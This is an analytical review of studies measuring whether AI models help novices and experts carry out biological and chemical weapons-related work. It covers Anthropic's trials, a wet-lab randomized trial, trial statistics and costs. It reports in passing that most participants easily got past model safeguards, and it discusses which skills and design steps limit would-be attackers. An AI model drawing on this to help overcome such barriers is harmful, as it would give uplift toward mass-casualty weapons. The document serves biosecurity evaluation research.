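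Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write the protocol by itself five times, with extra software tools. These attempts averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the biologists who used the model, and each scored at least as well as the median biologist. Five attempts allow only a rough comparison, but there is no sign that 16 hours of work by a biologist with a PhD improved on what the model could write alone.

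### Plans for new weapons

This kind of rubric requires a known correct answer. The virology task has one because scientists have published the procedure. There is none for a weapon that nobody has made, so Anthropic's trials on novel threats rely on experts to judge how original and feasible a plan is.

The first trial, in the Opus 4.6 card, involved 20 people with PhDs in molecular biology. They had up to 20 hours over three days to write detailed reports on new biological workflows, either with the model or with only the internet. Several experts, including former government staff, graded the reports independently. The group with the model scored about twice as high as the control group. Opus 4.6 did not differ significantly from Opus 4.5, and the graders did not broadly agree that any single plan was highly creative or likely to succeed. Anthropic had registered in advance that it would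 consider a result worrying only if the groups differed significantly and at least some participants fully succeeded. Requiring both is sensible, because a plan that scores twice as high as a poor one can still be poor.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked ten PhD-level biologists without experience of bioweapons or defence to write a detailed plan involving a catastrophic biological agent. They had up to 16 hours, and several external experts graded the results. Anthropic would have considered even one plan notable if graders judged it credible to carry out and substantially improved by the model, and could tell the results apart from those of earlier models. No plan met this standard, and even the best had technical gaps that experts could spot. The model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it.

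Anthropic calls this an uplift trial but describes no control group, so the graders had to estimate how much the model had contributed. These estimates are useful for spotting an exceptional plan, but they do not measure uplift.

Anthropic ran three new exercises with people for Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, but did not repeat the virology protocol trial. In the first, five teams produced catastrophic biological scenarios. Each team had a biologist with a PhD, an operational expert and someone skilled in using language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift for most stages of the work, but every plan had critical gaps. Participants' own estimates of uplift are even less reliable than graders' estimates. One expert who had tested Mythos Preview warned that people may find a model most helpful in unfamiliar fields partly because they cannot recognise its mistakes there.

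The second exercise, on novel chemical weapons, did have a control group. Seven chemists with PhDs used the model and three had only the internet, and each person worked alone. Anthropic reports that the model provided significant uplift but gives no scores. With only three people in the control group, even a large difference could be mostly due to who happened to be in it.

In the third exercise, which was defensive, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop from a hypothetical disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist outperformed all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Independent graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic considered this the strongest piece of evidence that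 Mythos 5 might be able to replace rare expertise, the capability that defines its CB-2 threshold. It still concluded that the model had not crossed that threshold.

The evidence is weaker than the result suggests. If the two kinds of team were equally good, teams without a specialist would take the top two places one time in five by chance. More importantly, every team had the model. The model could have erased the specialists' advantage only if they would have won without it, and nobody can tell whether they would have without a comparison group. The estimate of 40 to 95 days is also an expert judgement rather than a measurement of how long anyone took.

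### Novices and questions with known answers

Zhang and colleagues avoided most of these problems of judgement by using tasks that already had answers or fixed scoring rules. Their team came mainly from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. They tested novices on eight sets of tasks, all on paper or on a computer.

Six sets consisted of questions, 206 in total. In most of them, a participant had to select every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones. Each question had a time limit of 1.5 to 6 hours. Ten people, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, psychology or film, worked through the questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other two sets required programming. One consisted of three coding tasks of up to five hours each, and the other was a six-part virology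 design exercise of up to 13 hours. For these two sets, Zhang and colleagues recruited 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and randomly assigned them to work with or without AI. Most of them did one task.

Participants in the AI condition could combine several models from mid-2025 or earlier, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Those in the control condition could use the internet but no AI, and were told to avoid the AI summaries in search results. Zhang and colleagues tracked model use on their own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere. However, most participants were staff paid by the hour, who had little reason to cheat.

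The headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), where 4.16 is a ratio of odds, like UK AISI's 4.7, rather than of success rates. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high. That is still a large effect, and the interval makes it very unlikely that AI made no difference. Even so, novices with AI failed more than four times out of five.

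People with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions, they scored 27.7%, while people without AI scored 5.1%. On a similar test about human pathogens, the scores were 41.3% and 10.4%. Participants recorded their best answer every 30 minutes, and on most sets the people with AI kept improving while those without it made little progress. Short trials may therefore underestimate what a patient user can get from a model.

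The exception was the virology design exercise, where the control group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%. This difference is too small to mean much with about 15 participants. Zhang and colleagues think AI gave no advantage because they had given everyone the scientific paper on which the task was based, so participants had to interpret it but not find it. They had also accidentally left a required part out of the instructions. If their explanation is right, much of the uplift on other tasks may come from finding the right information. This exercise was also the closest of the eight to writing a full protocol, so its result is a reason not to assume that people who answer questions better with AI will also write better plans with it.

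Zhang and colleagues also had scores on four of the sets from experts who used the internet but no AI. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of them, including the virology test, where the experts scored 22.2%. But the novices had up to an hour and a half for each question, while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes, so the extra time may explain part of the novices' advantage.

### When the model does better alone

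On most sets, the best model working alone beat the novices who were using models. In a test of molecular biology techniques, for example, the best model scored 49.2% and the novices with AI scored 25.3%. On a broader set of questions about biology research, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. Some of the novices had experience in testing language models or writing prompts for them, but the group still missed much of what the models could offer, as members of the public did in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues.

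People did clearly better than the models alone on one set of questions from a difficult general exam called Humanity's Last Exam, scoring 27.8% compared with 21.1% for the best model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that human involvement helps more with open-ended questions. But the team stopped collecting data for this set early because a few participants had found some of the exact questions posted online, which may explain part of the apparent advantage of having a person involved.

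Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, but deferring has risks that a test score doesn't show, because a confident mistake that loses one mark on a test could waste weeks of work in a real project. When people with AI said they were 100% confident in an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for people without AI.

The models in this trial had their normal safeguards. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in getting past them. This figure comes from language models that read what participants wrote about their work, so it may include people who had difficulty but did not mention it. It still suggests that the safeguards of mid-2025 rarely stopped people from using the models for these tasks, many of which also have legitimate uses.

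The trial involved 57 people and more than 200 tasks, but only ten people answered the questions in six of the eight sets. Adding questions makes it clearer how much AI helped those ten, but not whether it would help other people as much. Each of them worked both with and without AI, so differences in ability cannot explain the result. But ten people, several of them used to working with language models, are a limited basis for conclusions about novices in general.

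### What graders reward

Grading plans and protocols requires judgement, unlike grading questions with fixed answers. Graders may recognise AI-assisted work even if they aren't told which group it came from. Zhang and colleagues found that answers written with AI were about 38 words longer on average and contained more step-by-step lists. Style will affect the score if graders find such answers more thorough or are suspicious of them. Anthropic does not state in its accounts of these trials whether its graders knew who had used a model.

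Writing style can affect scores even with a detailed rubric. In one of the automated virology tests that Anthropic gives to models alone, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below the 0.81 of Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers, which often skipped small steps that earn points under the rubric, and did not believe that the model had become less capable. This is probably right, but if longer answers earn more points, some of the uplift in a written-task trial may come from AI helping people write more.

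Results can also change after publication. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that people with Opus 4.5 averaged 0.668 in the virology trial, with 5.8 critical failures. Three months later, the Opus 4.6 card listed 0.61 and 5.6 for the same group, without explaining the change. The change in score is about two-thirds as large as the gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. If the control group's score stayed the same, the ratio of the Opus 4.5 group's score to the control group's would fall from 1.97 to about 1.8.

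Graders have nothing to check their judgement against when a plan describes a novel weapon. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot test the biological designs Mythos 5 produced, so it does not know whether they would work. Experts can reject a plan if they see a fatal mistake in it, but a plan in which they find none may still fail for reasons that only appear in a laboratory.

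## Why do wet-lab and written-task trials give different answers?

Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI answered biology questions about three and a half times as accurately as novices without it. In Active Site's laboratory, novices with AI completed the core tasks no more often than the control group. The choice of models can't explain the difference, because both trials used largely the same ones, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Safeguards can't explain it either, because Active Site's models had no safety classifiers, and their absence should have made AI more useful in the laboratory.

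*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* takes the contrast to mean that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work, but this doesn't explain why. The laboratory trial may have been too small to detect a real gain. Novices may have lacked hands-on skills that a chatbot can't teach. The models may have given bad advice, or participants may have failed to get good advice that the models could have given. More than one of these explanations can be true. The most direct evidence is for bad advice, which seems to have undermined about half of the attempts at one laboratory task.

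### Could the trial have missed a large gain?

Only nine people finished the core sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a modest gain, but it was less likely to miss one as large as Zhang and colleagues measured. The upper limit of the 95% interval is 2.6 times the control arm's success rate for the core sequence and 1.7 times for molecular cloning. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of finishing the core sequence.

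For cell culture, odds are a better comparison than success rates, because 55% of the control arm succeeded and the AI arm's rate could not have been even twice as high. The AI arm's odds of success were about 1.8 times the control arm's, with an interval from roughly 0.9 to 3.5. The odds ratio for Zhang's written tasks was 4.16, which is above that interval. The trial's size can therefore explain why small gains did not reach statistical significance, but probably not the whole gap between the laboratory and written results.

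Scoring explains some of the remaining difference, because written plans can earn partial credit, while a laboratory product usually requires every essential step to go right. Suppose a procedure has ten independent steps, and AI raises a person's chance of getting each one right from 50% to 70%. The average score on a written plan would rise from 50% to 70%, which even a small trial could detect. The chance of getting all ten steps right would rise from 0.1% to 2.8%. With 77 people in each arm, about two would succeed with AI and probably none without it, a difference too small to distinguish from luck.

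Active Site's results look somewhat like this, since the AI arm was ahead at most intermediate steps but did not finish more often. The problem is less severe than in the example, though, because participants could repeat failed steps.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Romero-Severson and colleagues hold that untrained people in biology often lack skill rather than knowledge. If so, a language model could greatly improve a novice's written plan without getting the novice much closer to a finished product.

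Abi Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that the need for hands-on skill protects the public. Scientists published instructions for most of the relevant techniques long ago, but in her account, people learn laboratory work much as they learn plumbing or surgery, by watching someone experienced and then failing repeatedly under guidance. A written procedure may tell the reader to handle a sample gently, but how gently depends on the sample and the equipment, and a novice can ruin the sample without knowing why.

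Olvera's main historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. It sprayed what it believed was a biological weapon from a rooftop and harmed no one. Olvera attributes the failure to the team's lack of experience with the specific steps. The case shows that money and scientific training can be insufficient. It is less clear that tacit knowledge was what the cult lacked, because good written advice might have prevented some of the mistakes she lists.

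SecureBio disputes that inexperience offers much protection. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and colleagues (2026) argue that “tacit knowledge” covers skills that differ enormously in difficulty. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or in weeks without it. Learning to carry out a whole procedure in order and recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years.

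Jia and colleagues accept that this last kind of expert judgement is a barrier, but claim that the simplest route to causing harm doesn't require it. Olvera thinks that each of the many steps calls for dozens of small judgements that people learn only through practice. Much of the dispute is therefore about which skills a dangerous project needs, and outsiders can't easily settle that because a detailed public answer would itself be hazardous.

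Jia and colleagues argue that basic skills are within reach, citing the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that US institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students, some still at school, who enter the iGEM synthetic biology competition each year. These numbers show that many people can learn laboratory work, but most of them had teachers, which Olvera considers essential.

Active Site's control arm is better evidence, because its members had neither teachers nor AI. Olvera writes that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to get pipetting right. Control-arm members who passed the micropipetting task typically needed eight, and half of the arm had passed by about the third day. These results and the arm's success at cell culture support SecureBio's view of basic skills. Olvera could still be right about harder work, because failure rates in cloning and virus production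 were high. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, and Olvera expects someone in an improvised one to struggle for weeks with failures they can't explain.

The tacit-knowledge explanation also fits poorly with where AI helped. If tacit knowledge were the main reason for the lack of a gain, AI should have helped least with the most manual tasks. Yet among participants who passed micropipetting, those with AI typically needed five attempts, compared with eight for those without it. The AI arm was also ahead in cell culture, and fell behind only in molecular cloning, which begins with a problem that participants can solve on a computer. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes signs that the models helped with tasks involving tacit knowledge. The differences are too uncertain to prove that AI can teach manual skills, but they are the opposite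 of what the tacit-knowledge explanation predicts.

Participants in both arms preferred YouTube, which Hong and colleagues take as a sign that demonstrations may convey skills such as sterile technique better than text does. This supports Olvera's view that people learn by watching someone. But it also means that anyone with an internet connection can get part of what an apprentice learns from a mentor. The control arm could watch the same videos, so there was less for AI to add. Demonstrations are less useful for answering written questions, so the internet alone may be a weaker baseline in written-task trials.

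### What the models got wrong

In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026), Joe Torres, a senior author on the trial, offers a simpler explanation for the poor results. He says the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a later study by researchers at SecureBio and RAND, examines how much this mattered. It reconstructs what participants did from the trial's records, their notebooks and their conversations with the models.

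They concentrated on the start of the cloning task. Before doing any work by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them. A participant who chose wrongly could not succeed, however good their manual skills were. Rodriguez and colleagues expected models to be able to help with these choices if participants gave them enough context.

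Of the 77 people in the AI arm, 60 requested materials and 12 succeeded. Hong and colleagues recorded 56 of the 60 as requesting the correct materials, but many of the 56 had requested incorrect pieces of DNA as well. Counting all 56 as correct would suggest that almost everyone who started solved the design problem and that most then failed in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore recoded each person's choice according to what their notebook showed they had used in their last attempt.

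| People in the AI arm | Original coding | Recoded from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the correct pieces | 56 | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | assumed to be 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those with a workable design | 21% | 41% |

Under the original coding, 44 of the 48 people who requested materials but did not succeed seemed to have chosen correctly and failed later. Under the recoding, 31 of the 48 ended with a design that could not have worked, and 17 with one that could.

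The 41% is an imperfect estimate of hands-on skill. People who choose the right design may also be more careful or more able in the laboratory, so the other 31 might have done worse even with the right design. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge this and treat 41% as a figure the success rate could reach. Judging people by their last attempt could also bias the estimate in either direction. Someone who started with a workable design, failed to carry it out and then switched to a wrong one would count as a design failure, which would make hands-on work look easier than it was. Someone who found the right design only in the last week had little time to practise, which would make hands-on work look harder.

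Success also required more than manual skill, because participants had to interpret test results on what they had made. With only 29 people, the uncertainty range is wide, at roughly 26% to 59%.

If better advice had led all 60 people to use a workable design, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task. That is roughly 32% of the AI arm, compared with 18% of the control arm, a ratio of about 1.75. The AI arm actually did slightly worse than the control arm, so this would have been a substantial improvement, but still a smaller gain than on the written questions. Wrong designs could therefore account for much of the missing gain in cloning, though probably not all of it.

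These counts cover only the AI arm, and people in the control arm had to solve the same design problem without a model. Researchers would need to recode both arms in the same way to find out whether the models made choices worse or failed to improve them. Rodriguez and colleagues also picked the part of the trial where they most expected models to be useful, so their result may not extend to virus production. Mak is an author of both SecureBio pieces, and SecureBio staff helped with the original trial. A recount by people with no stake in the argument would be valuable, though none of this makes the counts wrong.

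Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the 2025 models made, so they expect that future trials could find more uplift. Torres has noticed that newer models seem less likely to invent plausible but incorrect DNA sequences. Both observations are about the models' advice, and neither team has yet published a trial showing that novices do better with it.

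Newer benchmarks suggest that some weaknesses remain. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), which tests models on modifying laboratory procedures, reports that they do comparatively well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence but worse when a task depends on tacit knowledge or an expert's sense of the best approach. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests models on planning the kind of work that most of Active Site's participants failed at, but it doesn't measure whether the plans improve laboratory results. Its simulator reports only the first error that blocks a plan, so a model that stops making that error may still fail at a later step. A novice who gets the right design could also fail at a later step.

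### What participants failed to draw out

Models working alone usually outscored Zhang's AI-assisted novices, so the novices might have gotten better answers by asking better questions. On SecureBio's virology test, the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own, according to the Hindustan Times. That is about twice what the novices scored with AI, although some of the gap may come from the novices using older models.

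However, poor elicitation alone can't explain why written and laboratory trials differ. Zhang's novices gained a great deal on written tasks even though they left much of the models' ability unused. To explain the difference, poor elicitation would have to be a bigger problem in the laboratory than on paper. This is plausible because a written question already contains most of the information the model needs, whereas a novice whose experiment has failed must notice what matters and describe it.

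Photographs could help with this, but 40% of participants in Active Site's AI arm apparently never uploaded an image. The true share may be lower, because Active Site could count uploads only for OpenAI's and Google's models, and Claude accounted for about a quarter of use. It is also unclear whether uploading images would have helped them. People who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, although the interval runs from about a 40% reduction in the odds to a 50% increase.

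Participants' total use of the models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write). Because heavier use did not clearly predict success, Hong and colleagues infer that using models effectively may take more skill than their four-hour course provided. But people who are struggling may ask more questions than people who are succeeding, which could hide a real benefit from heavier use.

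Participants must recognise bad answers as well as ask good questions. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a George Mason University professor who has studied Cold War weapons programmes, argues that people who need a model's help can't recognise its bad answers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices because they are better at recognising bad answers and can ask more precise questions. Torres says that researchers still lack good data on whether AI most helps laboratory experts or people who are especially good at using AI.

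Failures caused by poor questions are hard to separate from failures caused by wrong answers. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models handled badly written prompts much worse than newer models do. If a participant asked a vague question in 2025 and received the wrong design, both the participant and the model contributed to the failure. A model that can work out what a novice means, or ask for the missing details, could prevent such failures without the novice learning anything about AI. Uplift could then rise quickly from one generation of models to the next, even if users don't become more skilled.

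### Which way the trials err

Luca Righetti, another senior author of the trial, writes for METR (2026) that we don't yet know whether trials like his overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effects. The answer depends partly on whether one means people's chance of success or how much AI improves it. Active Site gave both arms a working laboratory and the materials they needed, so both probably succeeded more often than they would have if they had to arrange these themselves. But if AI is good at helping people plan purchases or set up equipment, leaving those stages out would make the trial understate uplift.

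A trial is likely to understate the risk when its participants are worse at using AI than the people who might misuse it. Righetti notes that many participants may be slow to learn, and that other developers may spend months building tools that make a released model more useful. Olvera thinks tacit knowledge offers protection for now, but expects such tools to weaken that protection. Automated laboratories could take over delicate manual work, and AI could watch a person on video and correct mistakes as they happen. At present, she says, novices can't use automated systems because experts must painstakingly adjust them for each new procedure.

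Difficult conditions can also hide uplift. Active Site deliberately made the work very hard for novices, whereas a real group could give its members more time, let them specialise and hire someone with training.

Trials overstate the risk when they leave out obstacles that AI can't remove. Active Site's participants did not have to avoid detection, get past a model's safety classifiers or join the stages into one continuous project. The Hindustan Times reports that no published study has tested whether AI can help someone keep production going long enough to make a weapon at scale. Written-task trials leave out even more, because nobody has to carry out the plan. Their results probably overstate what people could make, though they may be a fair guide to how much AI helps with planning.

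Righetti still thinks the laboratory results should lower people's estimates of the risk from mid-2025 models, because most experts had expected AI to help more. He also warns that trials can't be the only basis for judging risk if they underestimate what models can do in the real world. The direction of error is easier to predict for newer models. If they do give correct advice where the 2025 models failed, the old result probably understates their uplift in cloning.

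Active Site's follow-up trial, which it had scheduled for later in 2026, could test this. If wrong advice was the main obstacle, many more people in the AI arm should reach a workable design, and more should finish. If hands-on skill was the main obstacle, more people will reach a workable design, but most of them will still fail to finish.

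## Why does a wet-lab trial take so many people, so long and so much money?

Active Site's trial took four people more than a year to run and cost $1.9 million, but it still had too few participants to reliably detect a doubling of the success rate. Much of the time and money a trial takes depends on the number of participants. The number needed depends mainly on how often people succeed without AI and how small an improvement the researchers want to detect.

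### How many people a trial needs

Even if AI makes no difference, one arm will usually do a little better than the other by luck. A trial needs enough people for a real effect to stand out from that luck. A common approximation for the number of people in each arm, n, is:

n = (a + b)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ is the rate with it. The value of a depends on how strict the test is, and is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test like Active Site's. The value of b depends on the statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, and is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%. The middle terms, which contain p₁ and p₂, measure how much luck affects the results. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference between p₁ and p₂, halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

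Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% in the control arm and 40.4% in the AI arm, and wanted 90% power. For these figures, (a + b)² is 8.56, the middle terms add up to 0.393 and the squared difference is 0.0467. The formula therefore gives 73 people per arm. A slightly more careful version gives 75, the number the team used. The team aimed to enrol 160 people to allow for dropouts, and enrolled 153.

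The planned success rates turned out to be far too high for two of the three core tasks. The team expected 53% of the control arm to succeed at cell culture, and 55% did. But it expected 58.5% to succeed at molecular cloning and 42% at virus production, and only 18% and 12% did. Only 6.6% of the control arm completed all three tasks. Hong and colleagues think the work was much harder for novices than pilot testing and expert advice had suggested.

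The table shows how many people a new trial would need if 6.6% of its control arm succeeded and the researchers wanted 80% power. For example, detecting a doubling to 13.2% would take about 250 people per arm (6.18 × 0.176 ÷ 0.00436). The last column applies a standard correction because exact tests, like the one Active Site used, require somewhat more people.

| Success rate with AI | Ratio to the control arm's rate | People per arm, by the formula | People per arm, for an exact test |
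|---|---|---|---|
| 13.2% (a doubling) | 2.0 | 250 | about 280 |
| 21.6% (15 points higher) | 3.3 | 64 | about 78 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 31 | about 41 |

A small trial can therefore detect a large improvement, but it can't rule out a modest one. A trial with 31 people per arm would probably detect a rise in the success rate to 30%, but if AI only doubled the rate, it would miss the effect almost four times out of five. McCaslin and colleagues accept that small studies can be informative, but warn evaluators not to overstate the results.

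Active Site's trial, with about 76 people per arm, had an 80% chance of detecting a tripling of the success rate, from 6.6% to about 20%. Five people in the control arm succeeded, so the AI arm needed at least 13 successes for a statistically significant result, and it had four. By the team's own figures, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate to about 12.4%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise it to about 17.5%.

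Even the 6.6% unaided success rate is uncertain, because only five people succeeded. The 95% interval runs from about 3% to 14.5%. Detecting a doubling would take more than 600 people per arm if the true rate is at the bottom of that range and about 100 if it is at the top, so a team planning a second trial can't be sure how many people it needs. Hong and colleagues suggest running larger pilots to estimate the rate, or giving participants longer so that more of them finish.

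Wet-lab trials need many people partly because of the choice of primary endpoint. Active Site required success at all three core tasks because someone who fails at any of them could not make a virus. But the chance of passing all three is much lower than the chance of passing any one, and low success rates make relative improvements hard to detect. Detecting a doubling of the odds would take about 315 people per arm for all three tasks together, compared with about 110 for cell culture alone. Researchers can recruit fewer people if they choose an easier outcome, but that outcome is less closely related to the danger.

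Most uplift studies are smaller than Active Site's. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 of them, in fields from biology to software, with the researchers involved and found a median of 110 participants. A two-arm trial of that size, using a task as hard as the core sequence, would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the success rate rose from 6.6% to about 23%.

Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that uplift studies should aim for statistical power at all, and they offer a different rule of thumb for sample size. They would first estimate the chance that a would-be attacker gives up on the AI system after a failed attempt. If that chance is 1%, they suggest at least 100 people in the AI arm, so that the study might catch successes that occur about 1% of the time. A group of 100 would have a 63% chance of including at least one such success. However, it isn't clear why the chance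 of giving up should equal the rate of success, and one success wouldn't show that the AI had caused it.

### What forecasters expected

Like Active Site, experts and forecasters expected more people to succeed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Before the results were known, the median forecast was that 12% of the control arm and 27% of the AI arm would complete the core tasks.

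The virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%. The superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, but even they expected AI to double the success rate. Each group was small, so the differences between them are uncertain. Still, the virologists' expertise doesn't seem to have helped them judge how well beginners would do. This is a problem for anyone designing a trial, because specialists are the obvious people to ask.

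The forecasts came too late to affect the design, because Active Site approached the institute in August 2025, when the trial was almost over. The trial's size would also have depended heavily on whose forecasts were used. For 90% power, it would have needed about 115 people per arm based on the overall medians, about 280 based on the superforecasters' figures and about 385 based on the virologists'.

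The institute also asked the forecasters how likely it was that a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. After learning the trial's results, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

A larger effect would have changed the forecasts more. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median forecast of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. By the formula, a trial could detect that difference with about 37 people per arm at 80% power. But the forecasters don't expect such a difference soon. Their median forecast for the AI arm was 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Distinguishing 11% from a control rate of 6.6% would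 take about 510 people per arm. A trial of ordinary size could therefore detect the 25% result, which would worry these forecasters most, but probably not the smaller effect they think most likely. Parry and colleagues point out that most forecasters have underestimated near-term progress on benchmarks, so laboratory results may also improve faster than forecasters expect.

### More than a year for eight weeks in the laboratory

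Participants spent eight weeks in the laboratory, but Luca Righetti, writing for METR, reports that the trial took four people over a year of dedicated work. The team had to design and pilot the tasks, obtain ethics approval and recruit 153 participants before the first session.

Designing tasks is slow because researchers can't tell how hard a task is until beginners have tried it. At Los Alamos, a technician checked that the task worked with the materials supplied, but it was still too easy for the control group. Active Site's core sequence was too hard. Romero-Severson and colleagues expect that finding a realistic task that is hard enough would require an "immense investment" in testing candidate tasks on volunteers. They recommend choosing a realistic task and making it harder artificially, for example with a time limit or mislabelled samples. This would be quicker, but a trial with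 mislabelled samples partly measures how well AI helps people spot a problem the researchers invented.

Active Site also had to recruit adults near Boston who had almost no laboratory experience and were free for four hours every weekday for eight weeks. An Amazon study, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, required participants in its biology group to have passed at least one relevant college-level course but not to have finished a degree in the field. Limits on experience and education make participants more like the people the researchers worry about, but leave fewer people to recruit. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a set of interviews about human research in AI safety and ethics, reports that long recruitment periods hold up other work and that a project can lose momentum while researchers wait for a funding decision.

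An outside ethics board and a biosafety committee, which checks that the materials and working conditions are safe, had to approve the plan before anyone could start. Both also had to approve every later change. Participants gave written consent and completed safety training online and in person. Trained safety officers watched them throughout, because beginners were working in a real laboratory without instruction. Romero-Severson and colleagues note that research without US federal funding may not legally need formal human-subjects review, but they recommend it anyway to establish that the research is legitimate.

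Laboratory work is hard to speed up. Cells take days to grow, and participants could wait up to 24 hours for a sequencing result. More importantly, beginners need time to fail and try again. A four-week trial would have ended before half of either arm had succeeded at cell culture, so most people could not have attempted virus production. Success rates for the core sequence would have been even lower, and the trial would have needed more people to detect the same relative improvement.

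Adding people can also lengthen a trial. Active Site ran a morning and an afternoon session to have enough space and workstations. A trial with 250 people per arm would have about 500 participants, more than three times as many as Active Site's. In the same laboratory, it would take four eight-week rounds, or about 32 weeks of sessions. The alternative is a much larger laboratory with more staff.

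A longer trial also makes it more likely that the models being tested will be superseded or updated before it ends. Righetti counts four new frontier models that came out while this trial ran. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that, while the researcher's team was designing an experiment, a publicly available model began refusing more requests after an update, and that the team could no longer use the earlier version. If the model changes for all participants at the same time, the comparison with the control arm is still fair, but the result describes a mixture of models. If some participants get the new version before others, it is harder to say what the trial compared.

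### From the last session to publication

Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session on 22 August 2025. Participants had spent less than a third of that time in the laboratory. The team had written its main analysis code before learning who was in which arm, so the registered comparisons should have been quick to run. But an independent committee had to check attendance records to decide who had completed enough of the study, and the team added several analyses.

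The advisory board also had to assess the risks of publishing, including any information hazard, meaning knowledge that could help someone cause harm. A paper that explained exactly where AI helped and which questions worked best would be useful to other researchers but might also help an attacker. Hong and colleagues don't state how much of the 180 days this review took.

Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers, nine had been published and four were under review. The teams behind the other three did not expect to publish them, because of security concerns or proprietary information. Published accounts often leave out details for the same reasons. One researcher complained that developers' reports may not make clear whether participants had a day or a week for the task. Such secrecy can be justified, but it means each new team has to rediscover practical lessons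 that others have learned.

Analysis also continues after publication. Rodriguez and colleagues had to read through notebooks and conversations to recount the cloning designs, and their recount appeared more than a year after the last session.

### What practice can shorten

Righetti thinks future trials can be faster without being less rigorous. This is plausible because much of the first year went into work a second trial can reuse. Active Site now has working tasks, scoring methods, analysis code, a procedure for hiding who is in which arm, and a plan that an ethics board has approved. It also has a better idea of how many participants will succeed. A team that runs trials regularly could recruit the next group while the current one is still in the laboratory.

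Other parts can't shrink much. Cells grow at the same rate however experienced the team is, and participants can't practise beforehand because the trial needs beginners. Every new group has to give consent, receive safety training and be supervised. Reviewers can approve a familiar plan more quickly, but someone still has to decide whether new results are safe to publish. A finding of large uplift would need more careful review than the first trial's results did.

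Newer models may also create work. Righetti points out that participants have to learn how to get the most out of each new generation, and that researchers have to search hundreds of pages of conversation for places where a model gave bad advice. If the team changes the tasks in a new trial to keep up with better models, it loses some of the benefit of having run the old tasks before.

Romero-Severson and colleagues estimate that designing, approving, running and interpreting a laboratory study takes weeks to months. That may be realistic for a pilot like theirs, with ten people and a three-day task. In Active Site's trial, the laboratory sessions alone took eight weeks, and recruitment, training, scoring and review would add to that even without delays.

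### What the money bought

Righetti puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million. That is about $12,400 for each of the 153 participants, or about $80 for each hour a participant was scheduled to be in the laboratory. Active Site had to pay for space, equipment, materials and staff as well as paying the participants.

Righetti compares the trial's cost with that of two well-known biology benchmarks. He estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and gives $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a large set of questions about biology research. The trial cost almost five times as much as the first and two-thirds as much as the second.

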